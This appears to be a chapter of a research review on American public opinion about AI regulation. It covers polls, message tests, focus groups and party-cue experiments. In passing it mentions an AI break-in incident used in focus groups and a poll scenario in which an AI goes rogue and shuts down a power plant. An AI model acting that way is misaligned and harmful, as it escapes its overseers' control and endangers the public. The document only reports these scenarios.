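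Democrats are probably slightly more supportive of guardrails than Republicans, though large majorities of both favor them. The June poll found a five-point gap between the parties, but the margin of error on that gap was about ±8 points after weighting, so there may have been no real difference. The January poll had almost three times as many respondents. According to the AI Policy Institute's *Generic Toplines* (2026), 85% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans in the House districts chose guardrails, and chance does not easily explain a seven-point difference in a sample of that size.

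AIPI recruited respondents from online panels that people volunteer to join, and volunteers may differ from other voters in ways that weighting cannot correct. AIPI answers that YouGov got similar results when it repeated some of the questions in 2023. This is only partly reassuring, since YouGov also relies on volunteers.

### When the question offers a better alternative or names a cost

In AIPI's June poll, support for oversight fell when the alternative was more reasonable or when respondents read an objection. AIPI deserves credit for publishing every question, which lets readers weigh the headline result against these others.

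| What respondents chose or supported in June 2026 (AI Policy Institute) | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails, over no regulation | 78% | 82% | 77% |
| A bill requiring safety tests, after arguments on both sides | 71% | 72% | 72% |
| More safety review, over helping companies develop AI quickly | 69% | 74% | 62% |
| Formal review before release, over light-touch oversight | 68% | 76% | 64% |
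| Required government review, over voluntary review | 65% | 70% | 62% |
| Government-led standards, over company-led standards | 62% | 67% | 61% |
| Government testing for security risks, after arguments on both sides | 59% | 56% | 65% |
| A temporary ban on more powerful AI, over no regulation | 63% | 73% | 56% |
| A temporary ban on more powerful AI, over guardrails | 21% | 26% | 18% |

Republican support was 77% when the alternative was no regulation and 62% when it was voluntary review. The second figure, still a comfortable majority, is more relevant to Congress, where voluntary commitments are a real option.

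Apart from the two ban questions, Democrats supported government testing for national security risks less than any other measure in the table. The question began with a statement that the federal government, which in June 2026 meant the Trump administration, was already working with AI companies on such tests. Republicans were nine points more supportive than Democrats. Chance alone could produce a gap of about that size, but the gap fits independent polls, in which Democrats' trust in federal AI regulation fell after Trump returned to office.

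*The AI Safety Majority* calls partisan differences "negligible" and gives 11 points, on export controls, as the widest gap in the study, but its crosstabs show wider ones. Democrats were 17 points more likely than Republicans to prefer a ban to no regulation, and 12 points more likely to prefer formal review to light-touch oversight. Majorities of both parties took the same side each time, so the poll does show broad agreement. But Republican support was weaker than "negligible" suggests.

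Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative offered. The wording of the ban barely changed between the two questions, but 63% chose it over no regulation and only 21% chose it over guardrails. Campaigners for a halt to superintelligence could quote the first figure, and their opponents could quote the second. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey that offered no alternative. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, surveyed 1,000 registered voters in September and found that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Some of them would presumably accept guardrails if given that option.

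Most of the objections in AIPI's polls concern red tape, slower innovation or too much government control. Politico tested safety against a stronger objection, that it would let China develop AI faster. The safety option tied among MAGA voters and won 54% of other Trump voters. In AIPI's closest equivalent, 60% of Trump voters chose more safety review and 24% chose helping American companies develop AI quickly. AIPI's question mentioned foreign competitors but not that safety review would let them catch up, and it used bioweapons and nuclear attacks as examples of the risks.

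America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, published a poll with a note headed "How to use this data". In it, the group advised that the threat of Chinese leadership in AI could soften support for restrictions on AI, though rapid development was still a minority position. Polling reported by TIME found that a large majority of voters were sceptical of the argument that the country must race ahead without regulation to compete with China. The two findings are compatible, since an argument can persuade some voters without persuading a majority.

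### Republican voters and Trump's own words

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, paid for a poll aimed at the White House. Morning Consult interviewed 750 Republican voters on May 8–10, 2026, while Trump's aides were considering an executive order on AI oversight. Rocco announced the results in *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals* the same week that ARI sent the White House a letter recommending mandatory testing.

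Several questions in the *National Tracking Poll* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) mention Trump. One describes the president as considering a plan to test advanced AI systems for security risks before release, and 77% supported it. Another quotes his view that AI needs some safeguards to protect the financial system, and 89% agreed. A Republican might say yes to either because of the policy or because of the president, and the poll cannot separate the two reasons. This hardly mattered for ARI's purpose, which was to show the White House that Republicans would follow if Trump acted.

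AI oversight also had strong support in questions that didn't mention Trump. When ARI asked how the government should oversee advanced systems, 71% wanted the law to require independent security testing, 17% preferred voluntary testing by companies and 12% wanted no testing standards. Third-party audits had 85% support. Loyalty to Trump therefore doesn't fully explain the results, although these questions also didn't mention any costs.

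One question is close to useless because two of its three options are nearly the same policy. Respondents could choose a safety review like the one for new medicines, a requirement that the government approve AI systems before release, or "neither", and 91% picked one of the first two. A month later, when AIPI gave Republicans voluntary review as an alternative, 62% chose required review.

The wording matters most on international agreements. ARI told Republicans that Trump could negotiate with China and "force them to agree to American rules on artificial intelligence", and 77% said they would support him doing so. AIPI asked whether the United States should work with other countries on shared safety standards, and included the objection that foreign governments might gain influence over American companies. 49% of Republicans supported that and 33% opposed it. Some of the 28-point difference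 in support comes from Trump's name, and some from the lack of an objection in ARI's question. The most important difference may be that ARI's agreement sounds like a victory over China and AIPI's like a compromise with foreigners. A real treaty would probably involve concessions, so the 77% is a poor guide to how Republicans would receive one.

### Trump voters in red states

The Institute for Family Studies went further and asked whether AI policy would change votes. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, with extra interviews in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Michigan, Tennessee and Utah. Each respondent read about a single candidate for Congress, who was either a Democrat or a Republican and held one of three positions:

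- making AI companies liable for harm to children;
- limiting state AI regulation;
- speeding up permits for power plants that serve AI data centers.

The researchers assigned the combinations at random and asked people whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. The candidate's score was the "more likely" share minus the "less likely" share, so 40% more likely and 25% less likely would give +15.

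Supporting liability for harm to children helped candidates of both parties. Supporting preemption hurt Republican candidates in the 17 states where Trump did best, and both Trump and Harris voters there disliked the policy. Toscano and Stone point out that voters in these states most reliably send Republicans to Congress, and that a primary challenge from the right is most dangerous there. In blue states, however, Republican voters favoured Republican candidates who supported preemption.

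Random assignment makes this better evidence than an ordinary poll, but the subgroups are small. Three positions, two candidate parties, three groups of states and two groups of voters make 36 combinations, with an average of about 170 people in each. Toscano and Stone also acknowledge that people overestimate how much one issue will change their vote. A loyal Republican may say that preemption makes a candidate less appealing and still vote for that candidate.

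The sponsor's conclusions go beyond its results. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* tells Republicans that faster AI development is a losing position, especially in red states. Yet the full report found that support for data-center power plants had "at most, some extremely modest negative effects" in those states. Only support for preemption carried a large penalty. The report also says that no pro-AI position wins votes for politicians, but then notes that Republicans in blue states like candidates who support preemption. A safer reading is that a red-state Republican takes some risk by backing preemption and very little by making AI companies liable for harm to children.

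### The industry's poll

Two sponsors polled voters on preemption in November 2025, when House leaders were considering adding it to a defence bill, and got opposite headline results. In TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), another Morning Consult survey, 75% of 1,978 registered voters wanted a single national AI policy. TechNet's *New Poll* (2025) put support at 76% among Republicans and 72% among Democrats. The Institute for Family Studies' *Poll: Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3-to-1* found that 57% of voters opposed blocking state AI regulation and 19% supported blocking it. Trump voters opposed preemption by 43% to 25% and Harris voters by 70% to 14%.

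TechNet asked people to choose between "a single national development policy" and "50 individual states mandating their own development policies". It didn't offer "not sure" as an answer, although 24% of all voters and 32% of Trump voters chose that answer in the Institute for Family Studies poll. The phrase "50 individual states" suggests chaos, just as "block states from regulating" suggests that Washington is taking something away. TechNet also didn't tell respondents that state laws would disappear.

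TechNet asked respondents twice whether they preferred a national policy, and 71% did the first time. They then answered about a dozen further questions, most of which linked state laws to losing the race with China or to burdens on small companies. Several included a reminder that states had considered over 1,000 AI bills that year. When TechNet repeated the original question, the share rose to 75%. Four points is a small increase after so much one-sided argument, and without a control group TechNet cannot show that the argument caused it.

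Many voters probably agree with both sponsors. In TechNet's own poll, 70% agreed that national standards could "still allow states to address concerns related to their own residents". When AIPI offered a middle option in June 2026, half of voters wanted states to regulate AI until Congress passed a law, 20% wanted states to set their own rules regardless, and 16% wanted to bar states from regulating AI.

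AIPI adds the first two groups together and reports that 70% want states to keep some authority. But a voter who wants states to act only until Congress does might be happy for a federal law to replace theirs, so TechNet could count that voter as a supporter too. Republicans' views are especially unclear. In AIPI's January poll they favoured letting states set their own rules by 45% to 41%, but when the next question mentioned federal law overriding state laws, they leaned towards that by 45% to 42%. The polls show that voters in both parties dislike preemption when nothing replaces the state laws. They don't establish what voters would think of preemption combined with a strong federal law, which is the bargain Congress would most likely have to strike.

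Safety advocates benefit from a distrust of AI companies that is hard to attribute to wording. *National AI Toplines* (2025), from the progressive campaign group Demand Progress, found that 78% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans distrusted AI companies to give safety enough priority, while only 18% of Republicans trusted them to do so.

### Testing quotations without names

Policy polls show which positions are popular, but campaigners also need to know what to say. For their January 2026 report, Toscano and Stone showed voters five statements by well-known people, in random order and without the speakers' names, and asked whether they agreed.

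Pope Leo XIV's statement did best, with 60% of voters agreeing. It asks people who build AI to "cultivate moral discernment" and to create systems that reflect justice and reverence for life. Senator Hawley's statement that AI works "against the working man, his liberty and his worth" and serves a rich elite came second, with 44% agreeing. OpenAI's Sam Altman predicted that AI would speed up scientific progress; 38% agreed and 18% disagreed. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, wanted to cut red tape and help American companies win; 35% agreed and 21% disagreed. The statement by the investor Marc Andreessen, which called AI perhaps the best thing civilisation has ever created and its development a moral obligation, did worst, with 32% agreeing and 31% disagreeing.

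Toscano and Stone conclude that voters respond better to calls for careful stewardship than to sweeping praise of AI. The comparison between Altman and Andreessen supports this, since both are optimistic but Altman promises less. The pope's lead is less informative because few people oppose moral discernment, and an AI executive could endorse his statement without changing anything. Hawley's statement does attack the industry, and fewer than half of voters agreed with it.

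Removing the names helped the researchers measure reactions to the words themselves, but voters normally know who is talking. A Democrat who agrees with an anonymous attack on rich elites may reconsider after learning that Hawley wrote it. The test also provides little evidence about reactions to AI safety advocates' central concern, because none of the five statements mentions extinction or loss of control.

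The sponsor had publicly opposed preemption before it ran the survey. Toscano and Stone say they worked to keep the questions neutral, and some respondents complained that the survey favoured the AI industry. Those complaints are weak evidence of neutrality, since people who hate AI may see even balanced questions as biased.

### Ranking messages by theme

The Seismic Foundation, which works on public engagement with AI risk, tested messages about extinction alongside messages about other AI risks. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 short messages, three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. On October 20–21, 2025, they asked 1,063 Americans which would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

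They used a method called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person saw four randomly chosen messages, picked the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times with new sets. Across the sample, each message appeared about 3,500 times. A simple way to score a message is

(times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown.

A message that won 1,200 times and lost 700 times in 3,500 appearances would score (1,200 − 700) ÷ 3,500, or about +0.14. People have to choose between messages, so they cannot call every one important.

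Of the six themes, jobs scored highest and children second. Weapons did modestly well, mostly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk came last overall. According to the paper's main text, it was worst or second-worst in most groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24, so the summary overstates the results by calling it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

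MaxDiff scores are also relative. Every screen produces one winner and one loser, so the scores balance around zero, and some theme has to finish last even if all 18 messages are effective. Trippenbach and colleagues call existential-risk messages "ineffective", but their test shows only that most people found the others more compelling. With three messages per theme, one badly written message can sharply lower the theme's average. Mental health scored poorly largely because of one message about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt reality. Without that message, the theme's average was zero.

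In the test, Trump voters were relatively receptive to warnings about AI-aided biological attacks, which fits ARI's finding that 83% of Republicans worried about terrorists or hostile governments exploiting AI. Such an attack is a catastrophic risk by the usual definition, and many safety advocates worry about it as much as about loss of control. The test therefore gives advocates addressing conservatives a reason to be careful with talk of extinction, but much less reason to avoid catastrophic risk in general.

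Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons why messages about extinction do badly: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to relate to dangers outside their experience. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. Participants in their focus groups cared a great deal about losing work, but they rarely connected it to politics and often thought it was their own responsibility to retrain. A message about jobs may therefore test better than other messages without leading people to call Congress.

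The researchers also describe AI as part of a wider grievance that the economy works for other people. Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic-aligned polling firm, similarly found that voters worry about being taken advantage of in a world that feels "rigged". Hawley makes much the same complaint from the right. But when Trippenbach and colleagues tested inequality as a theme on its own, people tended to pick it as the least persuasive, except those aged 25 to 34. Resentment of elites may work better as part of a message about jobs than as the whole message.

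### Dial tests with conservatives and liberals

The research firm Engagious studied how people respond to an argument from beginning to end. It held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in two rounds, on July 28–29 and August 13 and 20, 2026. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to a script to show which passages please or annoy them. Group discussion helps explain their reactions.

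In the first round, the script tried to make catastrophic risk credible by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Even so, participants supported the six policies in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The six were:

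- tests of AI systems by the Department of Energy;
- mandatory incident reports;
- a "kill switch" for emergencies;
- stronger export controls on chips;
- freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing;
- more say for citizens over data centers.

Between the rounds, the full story of the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face emerged. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the incident. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. The firm reports that the account had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that talk of future dangers no longer seemed like fearmongering.

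The script that worked began with current problems such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, then moved to the Hugging Face incident, future catastrophes and finally the policies. Conservatives accepted government action "grudgingly". They preferred specific measures to the idea of "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Liberals were more open to regulation but doubted it would work, since companies might ignore the rules or the government might enforce them badly.

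China worried conservatives more than liberals. Some conservative men feared that American rules would do nothing to restrain Beijing, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement. Their support fits ARI's 77% better than AIPI's 49%, and it suggests that some conservatives welcome an agreement if they see it as a way to restrain China.

The main weakness is that Engagious changed several things at once. The second script dropped the executives and added the incident, but it also admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. Any of these changes could have helped. Engagious used no control group and does not report group sizes or name a sponsor. Focus groups usually have around ten members, so one forceful participant can influence a whole group. The findings are best treated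 as promising ideas for larger tests.

Engagious also tested an optimistic script making the opposing case and reports that the script's arguments were weak. Participants did not believe its promises of miraculous gains in health, food and prosperity. But the industry did not write that script, and participants' worries about China suggest that a better one would focus on China.

### Motivating people and making a risk believable

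Trippenbach and colleagues found that extinction doesn't motivate people, so they recommend building a public campaign around jobs and children. Engagious found that both conservatives and liberals could come to take catastrophic risk seriously. Both results can hold because the studies measured different things. Trippenbach's MaxDiff respondents compared isolated messages and chose the one most likely to make them act. Engagious had dial-test participants listen to a long argument and looked at whether they believed it. Someone can accept that AI might escape human control and still be more likely to sign a petition about their children's school than one about that risk.

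The studies also differed in timing, as Trippenbach and colleagues did their fieldwork nine months before the Hugging Face incident. They argue that people judge a danger by how easily an example comes to mind, which suggests that a real incident would work better than a prediction. The studies support each other on this point, and both favour starting with everyday harms.

Trippenbach and colleagues disagree with Engagious about what to say next. They hope that anger about present harms will lead to safety testing, audits and liability rules, which would also reduce catastrophic risk, but admit that lawmakers might stop at age limits for chatbots. Engagious's script avoids this problem by explaining the larger danger before proposing rules. This seems the better plan for advocates of policies that make sense only if the audience accepts the danger, such as a halt to superintelligence. It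 may be unnecessary for testing or incident reports, since the first-round participants supported those without believing in catastrophe.

The Institute for Family Studies survey also suggests that voters are willing to punish a catastrophic AI failure when someone describes it concretely, even if warnings about extinction do not move them to act. About 70% of voters wanted major penalties for a company whose AI persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and nearly as many wanted them for a company whose AI went rogue and shut down a power plant.

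A direct test would randomly assign conservatives and liberals to a script about jobs and children, the same script with the Hugging Face incident added, or an unrelated text. Researchers could then compare how likely each group thought a catastrophe was and how many of its members actually contacted a lawmaker.

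## Experiments on political messages and party cues

Polls and dial tests record how people react to a message, but not how they would have answered without it. Researchers can estimate that difference by randomly assigning some people to see the message and comparing their answers with those of people who didn't see it.

In a poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation, 750 Republicans were told that Trump was considering security tests for AI, and 77% supported the plan. If a randomly chosen half had instead read about the same plan without Trump's name, and support had been 70% in that half and 77% in the other, his name would have raised support by an estimated seven points, give or take about six.

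Researchers have run several experiments on political messages about AI and many on party labels in other debates. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that attaches a party label to an AI safety measure.

### Speeches about AI and jobs

The most detailed experiment on political messages about AI took place just before the 2024 US election. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy. A control group of 3,304 read no message. Everyone else read one of three short speeches by an invented politician:

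- The optimistic speech predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote automation and AI.
- The pessimistic speech predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and gains for "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers.
- The balanced speech called the future uncertain and promised to do both.

The researchers then asked whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and 64% of the control group said yes. The table shows how many percentage points each speech shifted answers relative to the control group. An asterisk marks differences that chance could easily produce.

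| Outcome | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene (all countries) | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Wants politicians to intervene (US only) | −5.7 | +2.8* | +6.3 |
| Mentions job losses as a reason (all countries) | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign a petition (all countries) | −3.0 | −3.5 | +0.8* |
| Willing to sign a petition (US only) | −5.1 | −5.1 | +2.4* |

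The pessimistic speech had the largest overall effect on demand for intervention, though the effect ranged from 2.7 points in Germany to 10.8 in Italy. Among Americans, the optimistic speech reduced demand for intervention by nearly as much as the pessimistic one raised it. An industry campaign that promises jobs might therefore cancel out a campaign that warns of job losses. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a similar effect in an American experiment with 2,142 people, in which positive messages about AI's environmental impact lowered support for AI regulation.

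People who wanted politicians to act did not necessarily know which policies they wanted. Battiston and colleagues let participants choose as many as they liked from a list of nine. All three speeches, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulating or breaking up technology companies. Perhaps reading any speech on the subject made people more inclined to choose policies from the list.

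The effects also faded. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining differences between the groups. Yet the speech had received more attention than most political advertisements do, because participants had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue the survey.

### Promising to sign and signing

Battiston and colleagues also offered participants a choice of three real Change.org petitions, one matching each speech. About 43% said they would sign one, but only around 3% of the sample (320 people) did, roughly one in 15 of those who had said they would.

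Part of the gap comes from the survey's design. The survey company allowed a link to the petitions only on the last screen, and signing meant leaving the survey and putting a name to a public document. Still, campaigners face the same obstacles. The gap is a reason for caution about message tests such as the Seismic Foundation's, in which people only said which messages would make them likely to act.

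The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is too broad. The optimistic and balanced speeches made people less willing to sign the petition, but the pessimistic one, which is closest to what a safety advocate would say, had no clear effect. These results measure only intentions, because the researchers could not match signatures on Change.org to the speech each signer had read. Participants also read just one politician's speech, with no party or opponent, so the experiment did not test the fight between parties that advocates fear.

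### Did the speeches narrow disagreement?

Battiston and colleagues report that the speeches brought people's views closer together. Their best evidence is that the speeches tended to weaken people's existing beliefs. The optimistic speech reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic about AI and jobs, while the pessimistic speech made optimists in particular more worried about job losses. If people used political messages only to confirm what they already thought, each speech would have mainly affected those who already agreed with it. The effects did not differ significantly between the political left and right.

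The researchers also calculated an index of polarization:

4 × (share who are optimistic) × (share who are pessimistic)

The index is four times the optimistic share times the pessimistic share, so it reaches 1 when everyone holds an extreme view and the two extremes are equally common. Before the speeches, about 16% of participants with a view on AI and jobs were optimistic and 52% were pessimistic, which gives an index of about 0.33. Among the signatures on Change.org, 12% were for the optimistic petition, 36% for the pessimistic one and the rest for the balanced one, which gives about 0.17.

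This fall is less impressive than it looks because the first figure measures forecasts about jobs and the second measures choices between policies. A pessimist could sign the balanced petition without changing their mind. The signers were also a small, self-selected group. When the researchers used the petitions people said they would sign, the index fell relative to the control group by 0.037 after the optimistic speech and by 0.095 after the balanced speech, but rose by 0.013 after the pessimistic one.

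The index also does not measure the distance between parties. All of the speeches were about work and wages, and none carried a party label or mentioned extinction or loss of control. An American Republican who became more worried after reading the pessimistic speech might have reacted quite differently if the same words had come from a Democratic senator.

### What people choose when policies differ

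*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment conducted in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and chose one from each pair. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or technology companies, and worked either nationally or internationally. These features varied at random, so the researchers could work out how much each one affected people's choices.

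Proposals that put safety first won about 56% of the time, compared with 44% for those that favoured innovation. The other two features made about a quarter as much difference. Americans shared the preference for safety and government authority, but had no clear preference between national and international rules.

People's left-right self-placement did not predict their support for regulation or the kind they wanted. People who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally cared more about safety.

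Lundgren and Tallberg's result seems to conflict with American polls, such as the Annenberg survey, in which Democrats were 24 points more likely than Republicans to say the government had done too little. But only one in seven of their participants was American, so an American divide could disappear in the average. They also measured ideology instead of party, and asked whether AI needs regulation, which people can answer without judging Trump. Their result suggests that being on the left or right does not inevitably lead to a particular view of AI rules. It doesn't show that American parties agree, or that they would keep agreeing if their leaders took opposite sides.

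Another conjoint experiment, on a different subject, did find a difference between the parties. PoliSciData's *Voters Favor AI Over Offshoring, But Partisan Divides Are Growing* summarises a 2025 article by Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, in which 6,000 Americans and Canadians judged scenarios where either generative AI or offshoring changed jobs and prices. Respondents preferred AI to offshoring overall, and American Democrats had an especially strong preference for it. Republicans and Canadians varied more. Prices influenced respondents at least as much as jobs did, which is a problem for campaigns that rely on fear of unemployment, since AI might also lower prices.

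One experiment cannot show change over time, so it does not support the word "growing" in that headline. Democrats can also prefer AI to offshoring and still worry about AI more than Republicans do, and most polls from 2026 found that they were more worried.

### The "looming partisan battle"

In July 2026 the psychology news site PsyPost published a more alarming report, Dolan's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (2026). It covers "Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI", an article in *Public Opinion Quarterly* by Borwein, Magistro and the same three colleagues.

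Researchers asked about 6,000 Americans and Canadians who would gain and lose from AI. Their main analysis, which was not experimental, used latent class analysis to sort people into four groups with similar patterns of answers. People who expected AI to replace workers and harm consumers wanted policies to delay or prevent job losses, while optimists preferred retraining and education. According to Dolan, these beliefs line up with party preferences, and the researchers warn that politicians could exploit the division.

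The survey is evidence of attitudes that politicians could appeal to. The battle is a prediction, since nobody tested what happens when a party leader takes a side. The survey probably also predates Trump's second term, because Battiston and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by the same five people with almost the same title.

### How endorsements push people away

Experiments on other issues show that party cues can shift opinion when voters know little about a policy. Ma and Miles (2025) invented a free trade agreement and randomly varied the positions they attributed to the parties. Support fell when people were told that their own party opposed the agreement or that the other party supported it.

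An October 2018 experiment tested endorsements of automatic voter registration, which adds eligible citizens to the rolls when they deal with a government office, such as a driving licence office. Both Democratic-controlled and Republican-controlled states had adopted the policy, and most people knew little about it. Researchers gave 1,000 American adults a short description of it. One group received only the description, while each of the others was also told that Democratic leaders, Republican leaders, leaders of both parties or election officials supported the policy.

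When Democrats endorsed the policy, Republicans and independents expected it to make elections less fair. Democrats barely reacted, and an endorsement by Republican leaders had no clear effect on either party. Endorsements from both parties did not make people more optimistic about the policy, which is discouraging for advocates who hope bipartisan sponsors will reassure everyone. But each group had only about 200 people, with far fewer from each party, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also measured what people expected from the policy, not whether they supported it.

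Larger experiments during the Covid-19 pandemic also found that endorsements can backfire. *Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports ten experiments with 85,191 Americans. In October 2020, before vaccines were available, hearing that Trump endorsed a vaccine made Republicans more willing to take it and Democrats less willing. In April 2021, endorsements by Obama and Biden made unvaccinated people in both parties less willing to get vaccinated. Many of the people most open to persuasion had already had a vaccine by then, so the April result may not apply to a new issue.

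By contrast, facts about the disease and the vaccines moved Republicans and Democrats in the same direction by similar amounts, though some facts had no effect. If people respond to messages about AI in the same way, an account of a real incident from a source with no obvious party affiliation would be safer than a politician's endorsement.

The pandemic also shows that early agreement between the parties may not last. Baxter-King and colleagues cite surveys from March 2020 in which 89% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans approved of cancelling large gatherings, and similar shares approved of restricting travel. By that autumn, only about half of Republicans still supported travel restrictions, while Democratic support remained higher. Current polls on AI regulation show less agreement than those March 2020 surveys did.

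### What a party label does to an argument

Party cues may make people think harder about an issue in order to defend their side, and an experiment with ChatGPT supports this explanation. Another explanation is that people use the cues as a shortcut to avoid thinking about the issue.

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to talk 2,144 Americans out of an economic belief that most economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party, and saw a picture of OpenAI's Sam Altman with Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi, whichever they were likelier to dislike.

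Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning and by 0.86 with one, so the warning made the conversation 28% less persuasive. The effect did not differ significantly between Republicans and Democrats. People who saw the warning wrote more and argued more, which suggests that they were resisting the arguments rather than ignoring them. A safety advocate whom voters suspect of working for the other party would probably lose some but not all of their influence.

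### Getting in before the parties

If a party label changes how people hear an argument, it may help to make the argument before they see the label. Kashner and Stalinski (2024) tested this in *Preempting polarization* with 851 Republicans, using the issue of net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must not block or favour particular websites. Democrats support the rule and Republicans oppose it, but few voters know much about the issue.

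Every participant received the same information in one of two orders. Half watched videos with arguments for and against net neutrality, wrote at least 20 words about which side convinced them, and then learned where the parties stood. The other half learned the parties' positions first. Finally, everyone divided a 50-cent bonus between themselves and a charity that campaigns for net neutrality.

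Republicans who saw the arguments first gave away 21.6% of the bonus (about 11 cents), compared with 14.7% (about 7 cents) in the other group. A follow-up that hid its connection to the first survey found that the difference in support had lasted several weeks, unlike the effect of Battiston and colleagues' speeches. The writing task may have helped, since people had put an opinion into their own words before their party could give them one.

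Knowing the party line also changed how people judged the arguments. Republicans who learned it first were 16 points less likely to pick an argument in favour of net neutrality as convincing, although the videos were identical.

The same procedure did not affect donations from 841 Democrats. Kashner and Stalinski suggest several reasons. Democrats already liked net neutrality, so there was less room for change, and those who learned that their party supported it may have felt that the charity didn't need their money. Democrats may also find it harder to go against their party. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

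The result gives AI safety advocates a reason to reach Republicans early, but the experiment would be hard to reproduce as a campaign. Participants had only a few cents at stake, and few voters will watch a balanced set of videos and write a paragraph about them. Every participant also eventually learned the parties' positions, so the experiment cannot show how much this reduced support among Republicans who had seen the arguments first. Hearing the arguments early may protect some opinions, but a determined party leader can still change others. Kashner and Stalinski cite research on a flag referendum in which voters turned against a position they had previously backed once the issue became political.

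### The missing test

The experiment that would bear most directly on the fear of a party split would randomly vary which party or leader backs an AI safety measure. No published study appears to have done this. A few come close:

- Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, randomly varied both the content and the source of messages about AI, then measured support for regulation. Their topics were racial bias, automation and the social effects of language models. The abstract gives no results and does not identify the sources.
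- *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) describes an experiment in which people read about deceptive uses of AI by either Democratic or Republican candidates. One question asked whether to stop the development of powerful AI immediately "for the time being". In a group of 1,477 people who liked the Republican Party much more than the Democratic Party, 41% said yes. But the party label belonged to the people misusing AI, not to the supporters of a halt.

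The evidence that Trump has influenced Republicans' views of AI is only suggestive. *Support for AI Development* (2024), a project that tracks opinion daily, found that Republican support for developing AI overtook Democratic support in December 2024, the month after Republicans won the presidency and Congress. In a Harris poll that Axios (2026) reported in May, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. Axios suggested that Trump's enthusiasm may have reassured Republicans, but also pointed out that younger voters lean left and worry about entry-level jobs, and the poll results are consistent with either explanation.

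A direct test would not be especially difficult. Researchers could describe a bill that requires safety tests for frontier AI, and tell people at random that Trump supports it, that Democratic leaders support it, that both do, or nothing about its supporters. To have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point effect within one party, at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about

2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.10² ≈ 392 people.

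An experiment with four groups from each of two parties would need roughly 3,100 people, fewer than the 3,979 Americans whom Battiston and colleagues surveyed. A version in which Trump opposes the bill would require about 800 more. It would be worth including because Ma and Miles found that a party's opposition can reduce support among its own voters.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, a trial registered in August 2026, Wang (2026) plans to ask some participants to reflect on their economic identity and others on their cultural identity, with a third group doing neither. Participants will then divide $100 among four organisations that deal with different consequences of AI. The registration mentions no party endorsements, so despite its title, the trial will not fill the gap in evidence on party cues. When Wang last updated the registration, on September 6, the trial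 was still in development, with an end date of November 1 and no results.

The trial is also small, with 600 to 800 participants. It can reliably detect a difference in how the two identity groups respond only if that difference is about half a standard deviation or larger. The whole effect that Kashner and Stalinski found among Republicans was less than half that size, so a politically important difference could exist even if Wang doesn't find one.

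## What lawmakers and local officials say about AI rules

Voters can follow their party's politicians on an issue only after those politicians have taken a position. Researchers surveyed state legislators and local officials between 2021 and 2023, before most politicians had taken a side on AI. The most recent evidence on Congress comes from journalists and volunteers who have graded members on their statements and actions.

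### State legislators before ChatGPT

In December 2021, nearly a year before the release of ChatGPT, three researchers emailed the country's 7,355 state legislators a questionnaire about AI. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports that 129 offices in 44 states replied, a response rate of just under 2%. Republicans made up 65% of the sample but only 54% of all state legislators. Offices that answer an unsolicited email about AI probably care more about the subject than most.

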